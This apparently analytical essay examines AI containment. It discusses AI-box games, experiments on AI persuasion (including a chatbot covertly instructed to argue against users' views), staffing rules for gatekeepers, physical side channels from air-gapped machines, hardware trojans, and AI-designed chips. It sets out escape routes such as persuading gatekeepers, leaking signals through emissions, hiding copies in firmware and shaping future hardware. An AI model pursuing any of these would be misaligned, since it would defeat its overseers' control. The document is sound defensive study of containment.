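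Nobody can tell from the games how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample of humanity, three wins in five would be compatible with any true rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. In fact, they had volunteered or paid to play a game they had read about, and in several of the later games the gatekeeper already believed that a real superintelligence would win. The published record may also underreport gatekeeper wins. One reader of Datawitch's account had won easily as gatekeeper, never reported it, and wondered how many others had kept quiet for the same reason.

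It is also unclear how hard the losing gatekeepers were trying. Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, admired the first two results but asked whether the gatekeepers had really been so committed, and what motive they had for keeping the AI in. They had very little to lose. Both of Yudkowsky's defeats came against opponents with real money at stake, which fits Finney's suspicion, but he also won one such game, and three games are too few to settle the question.

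A person playing the AI is much less able than a superintelligence, so a win by that person suggests that a superintelligence would do at least as well. But the game may also be easier to win than a real escape, because the gatekeeper knows that nothing dangerous will come out. The rules also forbid what a real guard would do first, such as ending the conversation, asking a colleague or waiting a day before deciding.

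The secrecy is the game's biggest weakness as evidence. Without a transcript, nobody can check whether the winning argument would work outside a game. It may depend on the fiction, because in the standard version the AI player can largely make up the backstory, including how carefully the imaginary developers built the AI. A real AI can lie about its origins but can't change them. One of Tuxedage's opponents got the rule changed so that the gatekeeper decided the backstory. He won, and was convinced that he would have lost under the original rules.

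Yudkowsky's reason for keeping the AI-box transcripts secret is fair, since people do overrate their own resistance to persuasion. But because of that secrecy, the games are useful only as a warning that a person might let an AI out, and can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

### Measured persuasion

Researchers can measure how actual AI systems change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with skilled humans, and reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

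To give the humans a good chance, the researchers held a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after two long sessions with a coaching tool, which let them study their own transcripts and practise against the AI that had beaten them. The figures below compare each group's effect with that of a chat unrelated to politics.

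| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

No individual did reliably better than the AI. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had collected over £800,000 for the charity. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

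These effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence that builds up in everyday use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever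 the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

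One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the policy. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economics. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did see the arguments was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert group was also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to go on using it.

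An AI that repairs code has even fewer chances to persuade the people around it than a general chatbot does, so slow, covert persuasion looks like a weak channel. The finding is limited because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions mild and didn't train the chatbot to persuade. A gatekeeper who has to discuss with the AI whether to release it is in a very different position, because the AI can argue openly for its release. The participants who moved 21 points could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so persuasion can work even when it is obvious.

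### From opinions to broken rules

Neither experiment asked anyone to break a rule. Survey participants risked nothing by changing an answer, and donors could lose at most a pound, which the researchers had just given them. A staff member who lets an AI out of its box risks their career and, if the warnings are right, a catastrophe. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, so a shift in opinion is a poor guide to what people will do.

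Rules exist partly to stop people from acting on belief alone. A bank clerk may sincerely believe a customer's story and still refuse to pay without identification, because the rule applies whatever the clerk believes. A gatekeeper with such a rule could become convinced that the AI is harmless and still not release it. The persuasion studies measure how easily people come to believe something, and provide little evidence of how often people disobey a clear instruction because of what they believe.

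A reader of Datawitch's report pointed out that prisoners and guards play the box game every day, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. Another reader, who worked in a hospital system, remembered two alerts about prisoners who had escaped from their escorts while receiving treatment. They had the chance to escape because the prison had to send them out for care it couldn't provide itself, not because they had persuaded a guard. The comparison with AI boxing is rough, since prisons don't usually depend on prisoners' advice, and prisoners aren't better at persuasion than everyone they meet.

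A gatekeeper is also in a worse position than the participants in these experiments. The gatekeeper may talk to the AI for months, and one failure may be enough. The averages also hide large changes in individuals' views. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans. And the experiments used ordinary commercial AI models, which were not designed to escape confinement.

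There is little evidence that knowing the other party may be lying protects staff. Participants in the first three of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models arguing for conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs about as readily as models arguing against them, and that participants trusted AI more after the misleading conversations. Later corrections did undo the damage.

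Experience with an AI may help staff resist its persuasion more than warnings do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports that people followed an AI's lead less often over repeated exchanges once they had seen that it was unreliable. This protects staff only if they catch the AI being wrong.

### Influence that needs no deception

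Users come to depend on an AI that is nearly always right, even if it never deceives them. A team that has taken the AI's advice on two hundred faults, and found it correct each time, will reasonably spend less effort checking its advice on the next one. Even ordinary use builds some trust. During the first four weeks of Velez and colleagues' experiment, before any covert persuasion, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

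Dependence on the AI becomes a problem for containment when people lose the ability or the habit of checking. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a test in which teams assessed whether published social science could be reproduced, a task much like the checking that a box's operators have to do. AI-led teams did worse than AI-assisted teams, which did no better than human-only teams. A project that lets the AI lead the review of its own output may therefore get worse checks, even if neither the AI nor the people have bad intentions.

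Commercial pressure can lead a company to end an AI's confinement without the AI having to persuade anyone. Keeping a capable AI isolated costs money every week, and a manager who sees how good its work is will ask why it can't have access to the customer database. Datawitch observes that OpenAI and Google gave their AIs free access to the internet within months of launching them. One reader of that account thought the idea of a hesitant gatekeeper was naive, because a company has to pay for its research and will connect the AI to everything it can. Another replied that employees who read a model's output and approve its release are still gatekeepers, and that they overestimate their resistance to being misled.

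Pressure to give the AI wider access counts as the AI's influence on the outside world only if the AI does good work in order to get that access. The operators can't tell this from its record, which is excellent either way.

People may also act on an AI's behalf out of sympathy. Tuxedage warned gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI no matter what, and one reader of that advice thought it would be plainly wrong to lock up a copy of a human mind, or anything reasonably equivalent. Someone who believes that a boxed AI can suffer has a moral reason to help it, even if the AI has told her nothing false. Training staff to spot manipulation wouldn't stop her, because she doesn't think she has been manipulated, and she may be right. It would probably help more to give her an official way to raise her concern, so that sabotage isn't her only alternative to staying silent.

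Such feelings can arise in ordinary conversation. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers.

### What staffing rules can prevent

Operators can deny a boxed AI the chance to argue for its release, and they can require more than one person's consent to release it. People who take the box game seriously sometimes argue that if an AI has a 1 per cent chance of talking its way out, no other precaution can make the box more than 99 per cent safe. That follows only if the AI gets to make the attempt and one person's consent is enough.

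A project can keep exchanges with the AI short and narrow. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar limit by holding the AI to the debaters' typical message length and typing speed. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers attribute most of the AI's lead to the amount of information it could supply. But the slower AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world after weeks of preparation, so this kind of limit removes only the superhuman part of the effect. Restricting the AI to yes-or-no answers would remove nearly all of the effect. Neither limit is much use to a project that wants the AI to write programs or reports, and even a very short answer can settle a large decision.

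Operators can also require several people to agree before anything important leaves the box. If the AI had a 1 in 100 chance of winning over any one person, and two people decided independently, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning over both. But if an argument that convinces one also convinces the other half the time, the chance is 1 in 200, only half the risk with a single gatekeeper. Two colleagues with the same training who read the same transcript are likely to be closer to the second figure. It would be better if one of them had never spoken to the AI and had the job of arguing against release.

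A delay between the decision and the release is easy to add. On reflection, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to let Tuxedage out, and described it as a phase that had lasted quite a while. A waiting period might have given SoundLogic time to reverse the decision. Costello and colleagues' finding about corrections also suggests that a sceptical colleague could undo a good deal of the AI's persuasion in the meantime. Nobody knows how long the delay should be, since the follow-up on opinions came after months and nobody measured how much of the effect remained the next morning. Neither a delay nor a second signature does much about commercial pressure, which affects everyone in the company and doesn't fade overnight.

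The most robust arrangement is for the people who talk to the AI to have no power to open the box. However good its argument, the AI would then have to persuade them to persuade someone else, who would have time to think and would hear the argument second-hand. But somebody has to be able to repair the machine, update its software and change its permissions. Colleagues who talk to the AI could try to persuade that person to release it, and a sincere, well-liked engineer may be more persuasive than the AI itself.

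Separating the roles also doesn't protect against work that everyone has approved to leave the box, such as an order to a supplier. The supplier's technician never meets the AI, is never asked to release it and follows no containment rule. The project can have someone check each order before it goes out, and can tell the supplier which parts an AI wrote. After that, it relies on someone outside the project to question an order that looks normal.

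## Physical effects of the machine the AI runs on

The computer running a confined AI affects its surroundings directly by drawing electricity, warming the air and giving off faint radio waves. It does so even when every component is genuine and works as its maker intended. Staffing rules and checks on orders don't prevent these effects.

### The computer as designed and as built

Engineers describe a computer as a machine that turns ones and zeros into other ones and zeros. Physically, a one is a voltage near the top of a range and a zero is a voltage near the bottom. A logic gate, the basic element that combines ones and zeros, is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output quickly goes to one extreme or the other. Designers follow rules that give the gates time to settle, usually by timing them with a shared clock. As long as these rules are followed, engineers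 can ignore the voltages in between.

A sandbox's restrictions are written in terms of this simplified description. "The program may write to one folder and may not use the network" is a rule about ones and zeros. In the coding test, an AI could obey it perfectly while the machine drew more current and ran hotter for one repair than for another, because the rule doesn't cover current or heat. Nor does it cover Yampolskiy's example of the cooling fan. Any proof of a sandbox's security that assumes the hardware behaves as designed also leaves out these physical effects.

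Physical effects can also break the restrictions on a program. *The AGI Containment Problem* mentions a fault in memory chips that lets a program corrupt data it has no permission to change. People had triggered it from JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which is meant to prevent programs from directly accessing the machine's memory. Correct software was not enough to prevent this because the flaw was in the physical memory.

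In that case, people knew about the fault and looked for a way to use it. Two older experiments with electronic circuits are the usual evidence that an automatic process can find such effects without being told to look for them.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The algorithm improved designs by random variation and selection on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire by writing to its memory.

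The circuit could use 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, with no clock and no outside parts for timing. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond, which is tens or hundreds of thousands of times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each design. The algorithm started with 50 random strings and loaded each one onto the real chip. It fed each circuit ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and scored it on how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best design went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm bred the other 49 from the current generation, favoring high scorers as parents. It often spliced two strings together, and it changed about three bits in each new string. The search ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

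The best of the first 50 designs put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays a voltage as it changes. The last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson kept the oscilloscope connected throughout the experiment. Around halfway through, it showed waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The cells were behaving as amplifiers with a range of voltages, rather than as logic gates.

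Thompson used a program to find out which cells mattered. It held randomly chosen cells at a constant value and kept them that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and some had no wired path to the output. One cell did not pass its own result to any other cell, yet holding it constant greatly worsened the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

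The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. On a different part of the same chip, the best design scored about 7 per cent lower, although another design from the final generation was almost perfect there.

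The circuit also performed worse in later tests on a second chip of the same model. It never worked in simulation or when built from separate chips. The analysts explained much of the circuit but could not identify the physical effect that its timing depended on.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Layzell had built a board on which software could connect ten transistors through programmable switches. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but no capacitors were available for the search.

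Layzell's first attempts rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, and they failed because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. Layzell therefore rewarded any output, even noise, to give the search a starting point. The equipment sampled each circuit's output 20 times over 2 milliseconds, and the highest scores went to strong signals at a constant 25 kHz.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. Some circuits scored highly without oscillating properly. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that some of these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

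A receiver of this kind needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial, and an open programmable switch provided the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close, which confirmed to the researchers that the switch was providing such an input.

Other circuits depended on nearby equipment. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them an electrical path to ground.

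The radio was a failed oscillator with an unstable signal. It scored well because the test was short and rewarded noise. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, a magazine article that connects the story to the containment of superintelligence, incorrectly says the circuit settled on a reliable sine wave almost indistinguishable from that of an engineer's oscillator.

### From evolved circuits to language models

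Both experiments suggest that a search that keeps whatever scores well will keep a design that works through an effect the search's designers left out, because the score doesn't depend on how a design works. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the radio in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning. They argue that once an optimiser is exposed to the real world, anything that can influence its objective may become part of its environment. The designers of a box therefore can't assume that their list of channels is complete, as Lampson had already concluded about ordinary software.

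Dharna and colleagues also claim that a system able to achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox "will do so". The radio is poor evidence for this stronger claim, because half of the runs produced working oscillators in the same laboratory, with the same PCs nearby.

Neither system had aims. The algorithm contained no information about the PCs, and the circuits weren't trying to receive anything. The radio only received signals, so it is closer to Chalmers's worry about information leaking into a box than to an escape. That comparison is still loose, because the circuit didn't use any information the radio waves carried.

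These searches also differed from a language model in the feedback they received. Thompson's algorithm ran about 250,000 trials (5,000 generations of 50 designs) and measured the physical result each time. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because programmers simulate only the effects they think are relevant. More recently, *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes a way to evolve circuits directly on an FPGA in hours to days, and also says that software simulation is likely to miss details of the physical hardware.

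Training normally rewards a language model for the text it produces. An answer earns the same score whether the processor ran hot or cold, so training gives the model no obvious reason to learn about the processor's physical quirks. Developers also run a model on many different processors, so a trick that works on only one of them is of little use. Thompson proposed a similar approach to make circuits less sensitive to differences between chips and operating conditions. He planned to test every design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favour designs that worked on all of them.

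An agent that can run its own code is more worrying than a model that produces only text. If it can time its operations or read the processor's temperature, it gets some physical feedback that the text-only model lacks. It also may not need to search blindly, because its training text probably includes published research on computer security. These worries about capable agents are reasonable, but they are based on what such agents know and can measure, and the evolved circuits add little support for them.

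### What an air gap leaves open

An air-gapped computer has no network connection, but it still produces physical emissions, and security researchers have shown that these can carry faint signals out of the machine. The signals are usually slow and travel only short distances, and somebody must have a receiver in place to pick them up. *The AGI Containment Problem* includes radio emissions among the unintended channels a container should block, because an AI might communicate with outside observers by adjusting details of its computation.

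Emissions this slow could reveal a short secret, but they are impractical for copying out a whole AI. At one bit per second, an AI whose program and data filled one terabyte would need about 250,000 years to send itself out. A message of 50 characters, at eight bits each, would take less than seven minutes. Schroeder de Witt's argument about well-chosen bits applies in full to such emissions.

The need for a receiver is probably the bigger obstacle. A signal that nobody records has no effect, so the AI needs either an accomplice or an already compromised device within range. An AI with an accomplice on the staff has easier ways to get a message out. The risk is more serious if outsiders are trying to steal the project's secrets, because they have their own reasons to put a receiver nearby.

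### Shielding and its cost

Shielding means enclosing a machine or a room in conducting metal, which reflects and absorbs radio waves. Engineers measure its effect in decibels. A 60-decibel shield cuts a signal's power to one millionth. In open space, power falls with the square of the distance, so moving the receiver a thousand times further away has the same effect. A building in the middle of a large fenced site therefore needs less shielding than one that shares a wall with another company.

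A metal-shielded room is hard to seal because people have to use it. Doors need conducting seals, and every cable and air duct is an opening that needs a filter or a screen. A cluster of AI processors needs large openings because it uses a great deal of electricity and cooling. The metal also doesn't hide how much power the machines draw, and their heat must leave the room, so the operators must deal with both separately.

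*The AGI Containment Problem* notes that militaries are the main users of technology that blocks revealing radio emissions. The paper regards even an air gap as a significant burden on developers. A shielded room adds construction and regular testing costs, and it slows daily work because staff can't bring in their phones or fix faults from home. It would count as at least medium containment on the paper's scale, and few companies would accept it for an ordinary coding agent. Banning phones and other unapproved electronics from the room is much cheaper than shielding it and removes many potential receivers.

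In their 2012 work on oracle AI, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered physical isolation the easier part of boxing, and there are good reasons to agree. Engineers can measure how much radio energy leaves a room and add shielding until the level is low enough, but nobody has a comparable test for how well a gatekeeper would resist persuasion. Radio signals also fade with distance, whereas an engineer who hears an AI's argument can repeat it word for word in another city.

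But engineers can test only for the effects they think of. Layzell's laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, yet unplugging a soldering iron still stopped some of the circuits.

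## Hardware makers and component suppliers

Shielding and filters can confine an AI only if the machine it runs on is what its operators think they bought. Few operators make any part of that machine, so they have to trust their suppliers about most of what is inside it.

This dependence raises two separate concerns. The first is that hardware may arrive compromised or faulty, which would make the box unsound whatever the AI does. Computer buyers worried about compromised hardware long before they worried about AI. The second is that a confined AI's work and advice may reach the firms that make later hardware, and so influence the machine that will one day confine it or its successors. The extent of that influence depends on how much of the design work AI does, and that share has grown quickly.

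### From chip design to the data centre

Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, shows how many companies contribute to one AI server. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom, which turned the design into manufacturable silicon and supplied the networking (OpenAI, 2026). Celestica, a contract manufacturer, handles the circuit boards and racks.

Chip design starts with a description of what the circuit should do. Engineers turn this into a layout, a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire. They build most of the layout from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a single logic gate, and may add larger blocks from other firms. They also depend on specialist design software, whose two biggest suppliers are Cadence and Synopsys, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026).

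Most chip designers don't own a factory that can make advanced chips, so they send the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. In 2025 TechSpot reported that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC would make OpenAI's chip. The designer has to trust that nobody alters the layout. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), someone could tamper with the layout file on its way to the foundry, or a single foundry employee with access to it could do so.

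Packaging joins the finished silicon to its memory and to the contacts for the circuit board. The Jalapeño chip has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, and such memory comes from other manufacturers. Each rack holds 128 chips, and 16 racks form a system of 2,048 chips.

Firmware is built-in software that starts a device and controls it at a level below the operating system. An AI server has firmware in its processors, network cards, drives and power supplies, and usually in a small separate computer that lets staff manage the machine remotely. Each maker may issue updates for years after delivery. Babcock and colleagues expect an unsafe AGI to want to hide dormant copies of itself in firmware, so a second-hand machine may still contain a copy even after its new owner has wiped the disks.

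The data centre may also belong to another company. OpenAI plans to install Jalapeño with Microsoft and other data-centre partners. Anthropic will rely on chips from Google, a competitor. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that their deal will grow to 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027. Broadcom designed one of Google's two forthcoming AI chips and MediaTek designed the other, and both are due to use the same TSMC manufacturing process.

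| Stage | Who controls it | What a box's operator can check on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chip company, its software suppliers and owners of licensed blocks | The published specification, but rarely the design files |
| Fabrication | The foundry | Whether the chip passes tests, and whether a sacrificed sample matches the layout if the designer shares it |
| Packaging | The foundry or a packaging firm, and the memory makers | Markings and X-ray images |
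| Circuit boards and assembly | The contract manufacturer | The parts against a list, and the board against photographs of a reference board |
| Firmware | The maker of each device | The version and the maker's digital signature |
| Installation | The operator or a data-centre company | Seals, cabling and access logs |

Every company in the table belongs to the box's trusted base. The checks mostly confirm that a part came from the right company. A valid firmware signature, for example, means the file came from whoever holds the maker's signing key and nobody has altered it since, but the maker may still have written it badly.

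### Hardware that arrives compromised or faulty

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit, made before it reaches its user. It might leak information, weaken a protection or disable the device. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists trojans in AI processors among the risks of buying them from outside suppliers. MITRE's *Hardware*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to AI systems, covers manipulation of the hardware supply chain.

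*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states would have to trust to check each other's compliance with a treaty. It says that hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most security situations. They matter in this one because the states involved could plant them, and the users would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had introduced a weakness. A company testing an ordinary coding agent faces much less danger, but the same states might target a project with the world's most capable AI.

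These works deal with human enemies. An intelligence service plants a trojan for its own use, and a confined AI benefits only if it discovers the weakness or someone uses it on the AI's behalf. The danger for containment is that the operators rely on a barrier that isn't there.

Honest mistakes can remove a barrier just as effectively, and they are much better documented. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies built into Intel and AMD hardware. Some of these technologies are meant to protect data even from whoever runs the machine. The paper predicts that AI chips used to police their own workloads would have flaws that would take a major effort to fix, possibly including replacing millions of chips.

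The best-known attack on an isolated site is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Investigators traced early infections to a few Iranian companies, including suppliers of industrial control equipment, and the program probably reached the plant on a contractor's computer or a portable drive. The route is disputed, however, because some later press reports say a recruited engineer brought in an early version. Journalists have attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed it.

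Stuxnet was software, and the plant's hardware was genuine, but the case is relevant here because Stuxnet crossed an air gap through outside parties who didn't need to know they were carrying it. It also required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and its creators could work in the outside world for years. A confined AI would have neither advantage by default.

A leaked US National Security Agency document, published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding surveillance implants and sending it on. Other weaknesses are designed in. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the example of the same agency's Clipper chip, an encryption device whose official design included a backdoor for government officials to read private data.

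Other cases are disputed. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to circuit boards of the American server company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, Bloomberg stood by it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its AI chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any. No hardware trojan in a commercial AI chip has been publicly confirmed.

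### What inspection can find

The most direct way to look for a trojan is to compare a chip with its layout. A laboratory destroys the chip by removing material until the transistors are exposed, then photographs them with an electron microscope and checks the images against the layout.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well comparing a chip's layout with microscope images reveals changes. One team made ten small changes to the layout of each of four chips, altering 40 of 3.4 million cells in total. The other team had to find every mismatch between the layouts and the images. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where smaller numbers mean newer and finer processes.

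The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where only 7 of the 367 cells they flagged had really changed. An expert could look through pictures of all 367 fairly quickly, so the false alarms are not a serious obstacle.

Size is a bigger obstacle. The searchers needed about 36 hours to photograph slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would take more than three years to cover a chip of 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest a foundry can print in one piece. The newest AI processors also have much finer features, and some combine many pieces of silicon. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors spread across 12 pieces, according to SemiAnalysis.

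Dorschel and colleagues analysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the changes. But in all four generations they also found pairs of cells that do different things and look practically identical in such images. The newest generation was the most susceptible. In a small processor design, they showed that swapping such cells could defeat the separation between privileged and ordinary programs, which sandboxes depend on. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of these cells. Designers can also avoid the problem cheaply by identifying the lookalikes in advance and not using them.

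Buyers can test a chip without destroying it by feeding it many inputs and comparing its outputs, power use or timing with those of a chip known to be clean. *ATTRITION* (2022) lists claimed success rates of 79 to 97 per cent for several such methods, but argues that the evaluations behind them made the wrong assumptions about attackers. A test that catches most trojans in a research collection may do much worse against trojans designed by someone who knows the test. The buyer also needs a clean chip for comparison, which is hard to guarantee if every chip comes from the same foundry.

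Because close inspection destroys the chip, buyers can only inspect a sample. One chip may be enough if the foundry altered the pattern it prints on all of them. But if someone has swapped 1 per cent of a delivery, opening ten chips gives about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of finding a bad one. A 95 per cent chance requires opening about 300 chips, which would cost $9 million at $30,000 each.

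Both microscope studies assume that the original design is clean. If the layout already contains an unwanted feature, the chip will match the layout and comparing the two won't reveal it. AI does a growing amount of work at the design stage.

### AI in chip design

Google has used AI to help design several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that its AlphaChip system has provided more of the chip's floor plan with each generation. Outside researchers dispute how much better its layouts are than those of conventional software. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean says that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses the company's Gemini models, proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. The semiconductor company Substrate has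 used the same agent in its work on manufacturing technology, to speed up simulations of how circuits are printed on silicon.

Nvidia uses AI at five stages of chip design, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an account of a talk by the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally. Each new manufacturing process requires new layouts for 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. Eight engineers used to spend about ten months on these layouts, which an AI system now produces overnight on one graphics processor. Another system designs arithmetic circuits that Dally called "bizarre". One of them, which adds two 64-bit numbers, takes up 25 per cent less space than one designed with standard tools. Dally said that designing a whole graphics processor from a single prompt was still a distant goal.

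OpenAI and Broadcom took the Jalapeño inference chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished layout is sent for manufacture, in nine months. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI explored possible implementations, shortened design and verification cycles, and improved the arithmetic circuits. In an interview quoted in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that human experts reviewed the AI's improvements afterwards. He didn't think any of them were beyond human designers, but said people would have taken weeks longer to find them.

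An AI agent has also designed a small processor on its own. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word list of requirements, and in 12 hours it produced a complete layout for a processor about as fast as a cheap laptop processor from 2011. The agent ran test programs on its design in simulation and compared the results with those of a trusted reference simulator. Nobody has reported manufacturing the chip.

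Chip companies check designs carefully because mistakes are expensive. Krishna and colleagues say that a single tape-out can cost up to tens of millions of dollars and that verification often accounts for more than half of all spending on a chip. Engineers run design-rule checks, simulate the circuit and use formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design meets a stated specification. They then test the first manufactured chips. OpenAI was still qualifying its Jalapeño chip for production in August 2026.

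These checks are strongest where the right answer is easy to define. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, but engineers can prove that it gives the right sum for all of them. The circuit's appearance and origin then matter little to whether its sums are right. A rule for choosing what a chip keeps in its fast memory is harder to judge, because many rules give correct results and differ only in speed. AI already designs such rules. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at Berkeley used a system built on AlphaEvolve to find, in two days, a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3 per cent on Google's workloads. Lampson identified differences in speed as a possible covert channel half a century earlier.

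Ordinary verification can also miss a hidden extra function. Engineers check that the chip does what its specification requires, and a chip with such a function can still meet those requirements.

### How a confined AI might influence its future hardware

OpenAI writes that its deployed models are helping improve the infrastructure that will run future models. Google's Jeff Dean describes AlphaEvolve's circuit as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies." AI therefore already affects the hardware of later AI, which both companies present as good news.

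Babcock and colleagues expect an AGI with almost any goal to seek resources and preserve itself, and they mention that it might build new hardware for itself. In online discussions of AI safety, some people go further and argue that every step of chip production that narrow AI automates makes it easier for a more general AI to take control. Others reply that chip optimisation suits narrow systems, and that general knowledge of the world would add little. This reply fits Nvidia's circuit-design AI, which works only on circuits, better than it fits the general-purpose language models that OpenAI and Google now use in chip design.

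The argument that a confined AI could shape its own future container requires all of the following:

- The AI's work or advice must reach a company that makes hardware, and the company must use it.
- The AI must have an aim that lasts for years, and must care what happens to a later system.
- It must know enough about the design process, and about the future box, to tell which change would help.
- The change must survive verification, later revisions by engineers and tests of the finished chip.
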